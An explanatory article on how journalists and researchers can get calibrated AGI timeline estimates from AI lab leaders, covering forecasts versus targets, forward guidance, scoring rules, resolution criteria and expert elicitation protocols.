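# Getting calibrated timeline estimates from officials and AI lab leaders

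## What a date given by a leader can mean

A timeline estimate states how likely an event is to have happened by a given date. Journalists, legislators, investors and researchers often ask senior officials and the heads of AI laboratories for one, and the answers influence laws, budgets and investment. Many of the answers give a date but no probability. On 28 October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was asked in a livestream when artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people do) would happen. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as replying, "Our goal is by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher."

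The questioner wanted a prediction but was given a goal. Elsewhere in the livestream, Altman spoke more like a forecaster. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying OpenAI thought it "plausible" that it would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In a recap on X, he again called the dates goals and added, "We may totally fail at this goal", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

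Reporters resolved the ambiguity differently. The Information singled out a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who gave the same dates. Bellan (2025) left the word "plausible" out of the headline, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. When OpenAI reworded the date in June 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* described the company as "backing away", a phrase people use for a promise or an ambition but rarely for a revised expectation.

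### Forecast, target and commitment

A forecast is what the speaker expects, a target is what the speaker aims for, and a commitment is what the speaker promises to bring about. One way to tell them apart is to consider what it would mean if April 2028 arrived and OpenAI had no automated researcher. If Altman's date was a forecast, what he expected didn't happen, and how badly that reflects on him depends on the probability he had in mind. If it was a target, his company missed it, as he had warned it might. If it was a commitment, he broke his word, and people who relied on it have a legitimate complaint even if he was sincere when he gave it.

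Software managers have dealt with this confusion for decades. Steve McConnell's 2006 chapter, *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* (Microsoft Press Store), describes a target as a desirable business objective, such as having a new version ready to demonstrate at a trade show in May. The trade show is a good reason to want the software by May, but it doesn't affect whether the programmers can finish by then. McConnell defines a commitment as a promise to deliver specific functionality. The chapter summary in Microsoft Press Store's *Software engineering practices* adds that executives who request an "estimate" often want a commitment, or a plan for hitting a target they already have. The forecasting textbook section *1.2 Forecasting, planning and goals* (OTexts) also distinguishes between forecasts, goals and plans, and says that businesses too often set goals without any plan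 for reaching them.

The three are related, though, as a column in Communications of the ACM explains. An estimate is a curve of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a commitment is the point on that curve that somebody decides to promise. The columnist had calculated a 65% chance that a client's project would come in at its stated budget. The project manager asked whether he could quote a lower price, which he could do if he accepted a higher risk of exceeding it.

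A date given by a leader can be a forecast, a target or a commitment. Suppose the head of a laboratory privately forecasts a 25% chance that some system will exist by March 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2029 and a 90% chance by the end of 2033. The same person might reasonably and honestly set March 2028 as a target, because an ambitious date focuses the staff, and refuse to sign a contract for anything earlier than 2033. But a listener who hears only "March 2028", and takes it as the date by which the system is as likely as not to exist, has misread the speaker's belief by nearly two years. McConnell's remedy, in O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips*, is to ask whether any single figure is an estimate or really a target, and then to ask for its probability.

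OpenAI's later statements kept the same date but changed the wording. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals and gave an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. This is closer to a forecast than the October wording, but it is weaker, because "may" is compatible with almost any probability and doing a significant fraction of the research is a lower bar than being an autonomous researcher. By September the company had returned to its original term, and *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) claimed "strong progress" toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anyone comparing the three statements has to work out whether OpenAI changed its probability, the event it was describing, or only its tone.

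### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

Central banks faced the same difficulty earlier and developed terms for it. They practise forward guidance, which *Forward Guidance* (den Haan, 2013) defines as providing information about future monetary policy, especially the policy interest rate. In January 2012 the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, announced that it expected to keep its rate exceptionally low until "late 2014". *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that this announcement could mean two things.

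On the first reading the committee was describing the weather. It foresaw a sluggish economy and low inflation, and in such conditions its usual way of setting policy would produce low rates until about then. Should the economy recover sooner, rates would rise sooner, and nobody could accuse the committee of bad faith. Campbell and colleagues named this Delphic guidance, after the oracle at Delphi. (The oracle was famous for ambiguity, and they explain in a footnote that they do not intend that sense; a Delphic statement is simply one about the future.)

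On the second reading, the committee was promising to hold rates near zero for longer than conditions would warrant, so that people would expect a boom later and spend more now. This is called Odyssean guidance because the committee binds itself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. By late 2014 the extra spending would already have happened, and a committee looking only at the present would prefer to raise rates. If the public foresees this, it won't believe the promise, and the promise will have no effect. Campbell and colleagues observe that a central bank has only its reputation for accuracy and honesty to bind it.

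The same words can push a listener's beliefs in opposite directions, depending on how they are read. A business owner who reads "late 2014" as Delphic learns that well-informed people expect years of weakness, and may put off hiring. One who reads it as Odyssean learns that interest rates will stay low into the recovery, and may hire early. Den Haan lists the first reaction among the drawbacks of guidance that includes a date, since markets may take a longer period as a sign of a more serious problem.

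Careful reading doesn't always show whether a date is a forecast or a commitment. In April 2009 the Bank of Canada said its rate "can be expected to remain" at its current level until mid-2010, "conditional on the outlook for inflation", but the accompanying press release used the phrase "commits to". The 2012 paper had four authors, one of whom regularly attended the American committee's meetings. They acknowledged the temptation to ask him what "late 2014" meant, but worked from public information because that is all most listeners have.

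Forecasts by AI leaders are Delphic and their commitments are Odyssean, but targets fit neither category well. The closest central-bank case is the Bank of Japan, which in April 2013 gave itself two years to reach 2% inflation. Other central banks said how long they would keep a policy in place or, like the Bank of England in 2013, under what condition they might end it. The Bank of Japan instead set a date for a result, and a central bank does not control inflation the way it controls its own interest rate. Similarly, a laboratory does not fully control when it will produce an automated researcher. It can commit to spending money, assigning staff and building data centres by March 2028, but it cannot guarantee that the research will succeed, so even its firmest promise of a capability by a date includes a forecast.

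### What sets leaders apart from other experts

Unlike a seismologist estimating the chance of an earthquake by 2030, a leader who gives a date has information that other forecasters lack and some influence over the outcome. Den Haan quotes the economist Charles Goodhart making this point about central banks. Goodhart argues that a central bank ought to predict its own future actions better than anyone else can, because it has both modellers and rate-setters in-house.

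OpenAI's position is similar. Its September 2026 report disclosed that the median researcher there was using more than $600 of AI inference a day by mid-August, and that coding agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Outsiders could not have known either figure until OpenAI published it. The company also cautioned there that research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind such metrics. So leaders do have private information, but it is mostly about effort and tools, and they still have to guess how those turn into results.

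The other difference is that leaders have some control over the outcome. Altman's goals came with a plan to run the systems on hundreds of thousands of processors, and his company decides whether that happens. It can also decide to slow down. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It says it will slow or stop again if it finds the risk unacceptable. A leader's probability is therefore partly a prediction of the leader's own future decisions. OpenAI was also the first to judge whether it had met its goal. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met the September goal of an automated research intern "according to its own metrics".

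A leader's date reaches several audiences at once, and investors hear it as a reason to buy. Shah (2025) noted in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* that the October dates coincided with a corporate restructuring that opened new ways to raise capital. In *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported that the June plan came out on the day OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing, and doubted that this was only coincidence. Such timing is a reason to ask about motive but does not establish one. Altman's own explanation for publishing the goals was that the public had an interest in knowing them.

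Staff hear a leader's date as an instruction. Altman called the two objectives the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget. Rivals hear how fast they may have to move, and voters hear a warning or a boast. A speaker can try to rule out a reading in advance. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, tells readers not to take the company's reporting "as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors). OpenAI would not need this disclaimer if everyone heard dates and progress figures as plain description.

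People ask for dates for different purposes. Journalists need a sentence that fits in a headline, so qualifications get cut first. Legislators want to know whether a law must be in force before the predicted event, so the chance that it comes early may matter more to them than the most likely year. Investors compare the date with the company's share price and with when it will run out of money. Researchers want an answer they can compare with other people's and check later, and they are usually the only ones who press for a number.

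### Probability by a date, and how to judge it

A timeline estimate should give the probability that the event will happen on or before a chosen date. This is P(T ≤ t), where T is the unknown date of the event and t is the chosen date, and it cannot fall as t moves later. Suppose a leader says 10% by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2029 and 70% by the end of 2034. The chance that the event happens in the five years from 2030 to 2034 is then 70 − 40 = 30%, and the remaining 30% covers everything later, including never. If 2027 ends without the event and the leader has learned nothing else, the probability for 2029 should fall from 40% to (40 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 33%. None of this can be calculated if the leader says only "by 2029" and gives no probability.

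McConnell would object to this exercise. Another of his tips at O'Reilly is to avoid "percentage confident" estimates that lack a quantitative basis, and a leader's 70% seldom has one. His objection is fair for any single number, but a collection of numbers can be compared with what happened.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a leader makes ten forecasts at 70% and seven of the events happen, the leader is well calibrated at that level. If only four happen, the leader looks overconfident, meaning the stated probabilities were too close to 0 or 100%. But ten is a small sample. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer of the ten events happen about 15% of the time, assuming the events are independent.

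A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Someone who knows that about 70% of such events happen can say 70% every time and match the record without knowing which events are more likely to happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Suppose a second leader faces the same ten events and gives 90% to the seven that happen and 30% to the three that do not. This leader separates the two groups perfectly but is slightly miscalibrated on the cautious side, since every event rated 90% happened and none rated 30% did.

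The Brier score measures both qualities in one number. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. For the ten events above, the leader who said 70% throughout gets 0.21, and the one who gave higher probabilities to the events that happened gets 0.034.

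Exaggeration also worsens a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. If nine events in ten happen, a forecaster who said 90% for all of them averages 0.09, while 99% would have averaged 0.098 and 80% would have averaged 0.10. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Altman's first date has now passed, and OpenAI says it has its research intern. If he had put the chance at 60%, and outsiders had accepted the company's measurements, his forecast would have scored 0.16, the squared difference between 0.6 and 1. At 90%, it would have scored 0.01. He said "plausible" instead of giving a number, so his forecast can't be scored this way.

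## Defining the event and the date

Even with a number attached, Altman's forecast could not have been scored unless people agreed on what counts as a research intern. They disagree much more about what counts as AGI. In early 2026, people close to the laboratories gave very different answers when asked how far off AGI was. Altman had said that the world was already slipping past it toward superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Benjamin Larsen, who leads the World Economic Forum's council on AGI, defined it on a Forum podcast as a system that can do tasks needing human-like cognition in a range of digital settings, and said that some systems could already do this to some extent. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, put it five to ten years away. The three may well disagree about the technology, but that can't be inferred from these answers, because each man was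 dating a different event.

### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding, after the date, whether an event happened. Someone checking the answer "AGI by 2030" needs to know what event the speaker meant, how to measure it, what threshold it had to meet, where it had to happen, the exact deadline, which source to use, and who settles disputes. The interviewer should write all this down before the leader gives a number, because afterwards the leader and the critics will both know which interpretation suits them.

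Hassabis has defined the event more fully than most leaders. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and he has proposed a test for it. Infobae's *Demis Hassabis pronosticó que la inteligencia artificial llegará al nivel del razonamiento* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives everything people knew up to 1901 and has to arrive at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* instead gives a cut-off of 1911 and general relativity as the discovery.

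Either version conveys what Hassabis means, but neither would settle a bet. Someone would have to train a large model only on old texts and make sure nothing later had leaked in. Judges would have to decide how many attempts the model gets, how much of a hint the prompt may contain, and whether half of the theory is enough. It's also unclear how the forecast would be scored if nobody runs the test.

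The threshold for an event often depends on a small word, such as "most" or "all." On a panel in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that models might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work. Fortune, covering the same meeting, reported that he said models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. A model that did 80% of the work would meet the threshold in the transcript of his remarks but not the one in Fortune's article.

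The definition of the event should include where it must happen, because a capability usually exists in one laboratory before it spreads. In an earlier prediction, Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code. He gave a measure and a threshold but did not specify whose code he meant.

Deadlines are often less precise than they look. For the same forecast, the moderator of the Davos panel said "the end of the decade", Fortune wrote "within the decade", and NDTV's *A Tale Of Two Strategies* wrote "by 2030". Some people take the decade to end in December 2029 and others in December 2030, and "within the decade" can also mean within ten years. "By 2030" may or may not include 2030. When a leader's whole range is only two or three years wide, a year of ambiguity is a large part of it. The interviewer can remove the ambiguity by naming an exact day.

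The definition should also name the source that will decide the outcome and the person who will judge it. OpenAI announced that it had met its own goal by its own measurements, and nobody had agreed beforehand whether such an announcement would count. A judge should have nothing to gain from either verdict. Even careful rules leave gaps, so someone needs the authority to fill them.

### Hassabis's dates in 2026

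Between January and October 2026, Hassabis gave or endorsed at least seven dates for AGI. The table lists them with two earlier ones and converts each into calendar years.

| When | Where | What he gave | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Interview with Alex Kantrowitz | 3 to 5 years | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| December 2025 | Axios | 5 to 10 years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos panel | 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by end of 2029 or 2030 |
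| January 2026 | Davos interview with Kantrowitz | 5 to 10 years | Early 2031 to early 2036 |
| April 2026 | 20VC podcast | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | Google I/O | Around 2029, plus or minus a year | 2028 to 2030 |
| May 2026 | Axios | 2029 or 2030 | 2029 to 2030 |
| About ten days after I/O | Stanford | Around 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | WSJ Magazine | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

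In the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript of the January panel, the 50% comes from the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist. She reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had given even odds of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade, and asked whether he stood by that. He answered that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Fortune and NDTV reported the 50% as his own statement, but on the panel he only accepted her summary of his earlier estimate. *In Davos, Demis Hassabis bets 50/50 AGI arrives in five years* (Caparas, 2026) also credits him with the figure, so he may have volunteered it elsewhere in Davos.

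The longer estimate comes from a live interview the same week. Kantrowitz (2026) published the transcript as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus quotes the passage at length from the recording and also quotes the Stanford remark, "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". The Google I/O figure comes from Infobae's Spanish translation. For the Axios interview in May, NDTV paraphrases Hassabis as expecting AGI by 2029 or 2030.

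The October figure of two to three years is the hardest to establish exactly. It comes from a profile in WSJ Magazine, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Free Press Journal and Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) all paraphrase it. Tom's Guide and Free Press Journal directly quote only "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", neither of which contains a number. The Tom's Guide headline also gives only 2028, the early end of a 2028–2029 range.

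Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the laboratories' claims, compared the Stanford remark with the January interview and concluded that Hassabis had given two incompatible timelines within a few months. He has a good case. The ranges, 2029 to 2031 and 2031 to 2036, overlap only at 2031. In January Hassabis had said that current systems were "nowhere near" inventing a theory of physics or a new genre of art, and in the Stanford line Marcus quotes, he doesn't mention progress on either. Marcus shares the definition from the January interview and agrees with what Hassabis said then, but goes further and rules out AGI this decade.

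Part of the difference may lie in the definition. In the January interview, Hassabis required the highest human creativity in every domain and also physical intelligence, including the bodily control of elite athletes, and said robotics was "still way off". The panel's 50% was for cognitive capabilities only. Adding a requirement can't make an event more likely by any given date, so Hassabis could consistently have given even odds on the cognitive capabilities by the end of 2030 and five to ten years for a system that also had the physical ones. The two estimates are hard to reconcile if they describe the same event. If he thought it would most probably happen between 2031 and 2036, he should have put the probability of it happening before 2031 well under 50%.

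The panel also complicates Marcus's account of a change between January and the Stanford talk. Even odds by the end of 2030 and "2030 plus or minus a year" have nearly the same centre. The later wording is much more confident, because half of the probability lay beyond 2030 in January, and a range that stops in 2031 leaves little room for it. Hassabis softened the range with "maybe like", and nobody seems to have asked him how likely he thought it was to contain the date.

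By his own account, Hassabis's view has mostly stayed the same. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that, on the 20VC podcast, he traced it back to 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, and said "we're pretty much on track". In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, Kantrowitz (2025) recorded his January 2025 estimate as "three to five years", under the same definition of all cognitive capabilities. The midpoint of that range is January 2029. His October 2026 estimate of "two to three years" has a midpoint of about April 2029, so the implied date moved by only about three months over 21 months.

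His October estimate does look like a real change from the three to five years that Free Press Journal reports he gave earlier in 2026. If he gave that earlier figure around the time of the Stanford talk, the midpoint has since fallen by eighteen months, from four years to two and a half. Five of those months are time that passed, and the other thirteen are a change of view, which fits his remark about updating.

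It is harder to explain why his estimate moved out to five to ten years and then back. The added physical requirement could explain the range he gave in the January interview, but Tom's Guide reports the same range from December without saying what definition he used. He also admitted, according to Tom's Guide, that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention, so a change of tone isn't good evidence of a change of belief. An interviewer could have settled most of this by repeating the previous question word for word, getting a number, and only then asking about a new definition.

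### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It keeps its questions almost identical across surveys so that it can compare the answers over time. Within each survey, according to its *FAQ*, it also randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions, which shows how much the wording matters.

The largest known effect comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. In the newest edition, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the researchers surveyed gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports both dates and adds that the survey's authors don't know why the 56-year gap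 is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording explain some of it.

The gap is puzzling because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines did every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what job would still need a person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, explains that the question about occupations also requires economic deployment. But Portfolio describes it as asking when automating every occupation would be feasible. If careful readers interpret the question differently, respondents probably did too.

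The gap has persisted even as the dates have moved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and reported dates of 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. In 2022 the two dates were 2059 and 2164. These surveys are poor guides to what the head of a laboratory believes today. Only 10% of those invited to the newest one responded, the team that ran it thinks it underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, and the answers are nearly two years old. The surveys are useful here because they show that a leader asked about "jobs" and a leader asked about "tasks" could share the same view of the technology and give dates decades apart.

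The choice of probability can matter almost as much. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A reporter could truthfully have written either that researchers thought it might happen within four years or that they expected it to take more than twenty.

An interviewer can fix the year and ask for the probability ("How likely is it by the end of 2029?") or fix the probability and ask for the year ("When does the chance reach 50%?"). Someone with a settled view would answer both questions from the same probability curve. Most people have no such curve in mind and work out an answer when asked, so the year or percentage in the question can influence it. AI Impacts gives each survey respondent one form of the question throughout, to avoid confusion. It found in early editions of the survey that answers depend on framing,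 and it has kept all the versions since.

With a single leader, it's better to ask both for the probability by a given year and for the year when the probability reaches a given level, then compare the answers. Suppose a leader says that the chance reaches 50% in 2033, but later puts the probability by the end of 2033 at 70%. These answers conflict, so the interviewer should repeat both and ask the leader to choose. Until then, the interviewer knows only that the leader's figure for 2033 is between 50% and 70%.

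### Asking for both sides

People also tend to overrate the possibility they are asked about. Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested this on national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. He wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one version at random. For example, half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two statements are opposites, so the average answers should add up to 100%. They added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

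Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever they are asked to consider. Both explanations would apply to a leader asked "Will we have AGI by 2030?", perhaps more strongly because the leader has spent years imagining it. Most of Friedman's questions were about present facts. The officials leaned even further toward "true" on forecasts, although he cautions that those questions may simply have been harder.

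An interviewer should ask for the probability that the event will happen by the date and, separately, for the probability that the date will pass without it. If a leader answers 60% and 50%, the total is 110%. Subtracting half the excess from each answer gives 55% for the event, and scaling both down proportionally gives 54.5%. Either is a reasonable provisional figure, but the interviewer should show the leader the mismatch so that the leader can correct it in person.

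This rule goes beyond Friedman's experiment, in which nobody answered both versions. A leader who hears the two questions in a row will just subtract the first answer from 100. The interviewer should leave some time between them and, before asking the second, have the leader describe how the world would look if the deadline passed without the event. This follows Friedman's advice to spread the probability over several explanations or outcomes instead of rating one. His example is the aluminium tubes Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts concentrated on whether the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets.

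A gap of 56 years between two definitions matters far more than an excess of 10 points over two answers. If the interview is short, time should go to the definition first.

### A model question

The question below leaves out physical work and Einstein-like discovery, so some leaders will object that passing the test falls short of AGI. They may be right, and a lab could also train a system specifically for such a test. The interviewer should let the leader propose changes to the question before the leader gives a number, and should record those changes. The last part covers a harder event, so that any later change of definition will be easy to see. The deadline falls after Hassabis's October range ends but in the middle of his Stanford range, so the result will help show which forecast was more accurate.

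> I am asking what you expect to happen, whatever your company's targets are. By 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2029, will any AI system, built by any organisation in any country and whether or not it is on sale, have passed the following test? The test has 200 projects, ten from each of 20 occupations in which people work mainly at a computer. Each project takes an experienced professional about 40 hours, and the organisers keep all of them secret until the test. The system gets the same instructions and files as the professional and works without human help. Three specialists compare the two pieces of work without knowing which is which. The system passes if at least two of the three rate its work as good or better in at least 160 projects, including at least five in every occupation, and if running it costs less than paying the professionals. The answer will come from a report by the UK AI Security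 Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published by 31 March 2030. If the Institute has not run the test, a panel of three will decide by 30 June 2030, from published evidence, whether any system that existed at the deadline would probably have passed. The panel also settles any dispute about these rules, by majority. You and I each choose one member, and those two choose the third. None of them may work for an AI developer or own shares in one. Please allow for everything that could prevent or delay the event, including new laws, a war, or a decision by your own company to slow down. (a) What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the answer is yes? (b) In which year does the probability reach 50%? If you think it never will, please say so. (c) [Ask later in the interview.] How could 2029 end with professionals still ahead on this test, and what is the probability that it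 ends that way, with no system having passed? (d) If the system also had to produce a new scientific theory that the panel judged comparable to special relativity, what would your answer to (a) be?

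## Drawing a probability distribution from a leader in an interview

The model question produces a probability for one date and a year for even odds. It doesn't establish how early or late the leader thinks the event could come, or how likely it is never to come. That takes a probability distribution, which for a timeline is the curve of P(T ≤ t), the probability that the event happens by each date t. Statisticians, engineers and ecologists have standard procedures for getting such curves from experts, a practice known as expert elicitation. Most of these procedures are designed for panels and take much longer than the 50 minutes that the head of a laboratory may offer. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, allows two to six weeks for one group to answer up to 30 questions.

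The order of the questions matters because people tend to start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The statistician Tony O'Hagan tested this on people who attended his courses, as he describes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019). He asked how likely it was that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had given their religion as Muslim in the 2011 census, and that more than 2 million had. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions, and this pattern held in all ten courses apart from a single reversal in one. O'Hagan notes that his participants weren't a random sample, but he did randomise the order. A leader who has just heard the interviewer say "2030" can probably be anchored in the same way.

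### Procedures for panels

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator asks each expert to write down privately a plausible range for the unknown quantity, then a median, the value that the quantity is as likely to be above as below. The experts usually then give quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. Software fits a curve to each expert's figures, and the experts compare the curves and discuss why they differ. Finally, the group agrees on a single set of judgements, those that a rational impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion.

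SHELF produces a full probability distribution, which is what a timeline estimate needs. Its developers say it works for a single expert "with only trivial modification". That is true of the questions, but a single expert has no other experts to debate. The case for SHELF rests mainly on experiments that tested its steps separately. O'Hagan illustrates the method with a panel on the future incidence of long-term illness among elderly people in the UK, but nobody could score the panel's estimates at the time.

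In Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, experts work separately and don't have to agree. Along with the real questions, they answer seed questions, whose answers the facilitator already knows or soon will. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The analyst then uses the seed questions to compute a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least this badly by chance. A separate score is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, then takes a weighted average of the panel's distributions. Experts with very poor calibration can get no weight.

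The calibration score also works for yes-or-no events, as Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, set out. Suppose an expert gives n events the probability p, and a share s of them happen. The mismatch is

I = s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)),

and the analyst compares 2nI, added up over all the probabilities the expert used, with a chi-square distribution. If an expert gives 75% to ten events and only five happen, I is 0.144, 2nI is 2.88, and the calibration score is about 0.09. If the expert gives 75% to twenty events and ten happen, the error is the same size but the score drops to about 0.016. With few questions, luck remains a good excuse.

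Hanea and Nane found that ten yes-or-no questions poorly distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. One real forecaster's probabilities on 15 questions fitted the outcomes very badly, yet the forecaster scored above 0.9 on all three versions of the calibration score they compared. For questions about quantities, they report that practitioners consider eight to ten enough. An interviewer with little time should therefore ask a leader seed questions about quantities instead of yes-or-no events.

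Seed questions are worth asking even when there is only one leader and so no weights to assign. According to Hemming and colleagues, a forecasting tournament confirmed that past performance on similar questions can identify the most valuable experts. They also report that research has found age, experience, publications and peer recommendations to be very poor guides, so running a laboratory is little evidence that someone gives good probabilities.

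IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored the tournament, which began in 2011 and tested the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) among other methods. An expert estimating a quantity gives four answers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies in the range. For the probability of an event, the expert gives only a lowest, a highest and a best figure. Hemming and colleagues put the extremes first so that experts consider the evidence for each extreme before a best guess can anchor their estimates.

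The analyst next converts every range to the same confidence level by simple proportion. If an expert's best guess is the end of 2029, the latest plausible date is the end of 2036, and the expert is 70% sure of the range, an analyst who wants 80% ranges stretches the seven years between those dates to eight (7 × 80/70), which moves the latest date to the end of 2037. Experts are asked to choose their own confidence level first because Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found in 2010, as Hemming and colleagues report, that experts were less overconfident when they did.

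In a small exercise, O'Hagan asked participants in one course to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow, a trip that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some had to start by giving a journey time they were 95% sure they wouldn't exceed, and others one they were "almost sure" they wouldn't. Both groups gave about 90 minutes on average. People seem to have a rough sense of "very likely" and to give the same range whatever percentage they are asked for.

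After the first round of IDEA, the experts see one another's estimates under code names and discuss them with a facilitator, who does not seek agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these. In one example from the guide, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. The first-round average was 10.16 because one person's guess was far above everyone else's. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. This teaching example makes the method look especially good, since taking the median in the first round would have removed most of the error, but it shows how much one misreading or bad guess can affect an average.

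IDEA has the most relevant test record for forecasts. Hanea and Nane report that the team using it came second in the tournament with a fraction of the winning team's participants. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test in which 76 people, randomly assigned to eight groups, answered questions about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers scored the answers once the outcomes were known and concluded that the method was practical and cost-effective. The tournament questions that Hanea and Nane analysed all resolved within twelve months, so they offer little direct evidence about how well IDEA works for forecasting a date ten years away.

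Delphi is older and allows less conversation. According to Experts in Uncertainty, a site on elicitation methods, experts answer anonymously in repeated rounds and see limited feedback about the group's answers between rounds. The organisers then combine the individual answers from the last round by a rule, usually with equal weights. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding a single discussion stage to a standard Delphi process makes the answers more accurate. Anonymity protects junior experts from having to contradict senior ones, but a leader who will be quoted by name doesn't have that protection.

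Someone who interviews several leaders will want to combine their curves. IDEA usually averages the experts' values, which here would mean averaging their dates. Hemming and colleagues keep this method because it is simple, though they acknowledge that two large studies found it worse than averaging the distributions. For timelines, an interviewer can easily average the probabilities the leaders give for each date instead.

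### One leader in 50 minutes

The sequence below borrows from all four procedures. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole, so the table shows which parts researchers have tried on panels and which are only reasonable extensions.

| Minutes | What the interviewer asks for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Eight seed questions with numerical answers | Tested on panels; eight is the bare minimum |
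| 12–15 | The leader's own restatement of the event | Part of IDEA; inferred for one person |
| 15–20 | Earliest and latest plausible dates, and how sure the leader is of the range | Format tested on panels; inferred for AI dates |
| 20–23 | The date with even odds, and the chance of never | Median is standard; the chance of never is inferred |
| 23–31 | Reasons the date could be too early, then too late | Used in tested protocols; separate effect unclear |
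| 31–38 | Similar past projects and how long they took | Part of tested forecaster training; inferred here |
| 38–45 | Reactions to the yearly chances the answers imply | Precedent in medicine; inferred here |
| 45–50 | A second estimate of every figure | Tested after group discussion; inferred for one person |

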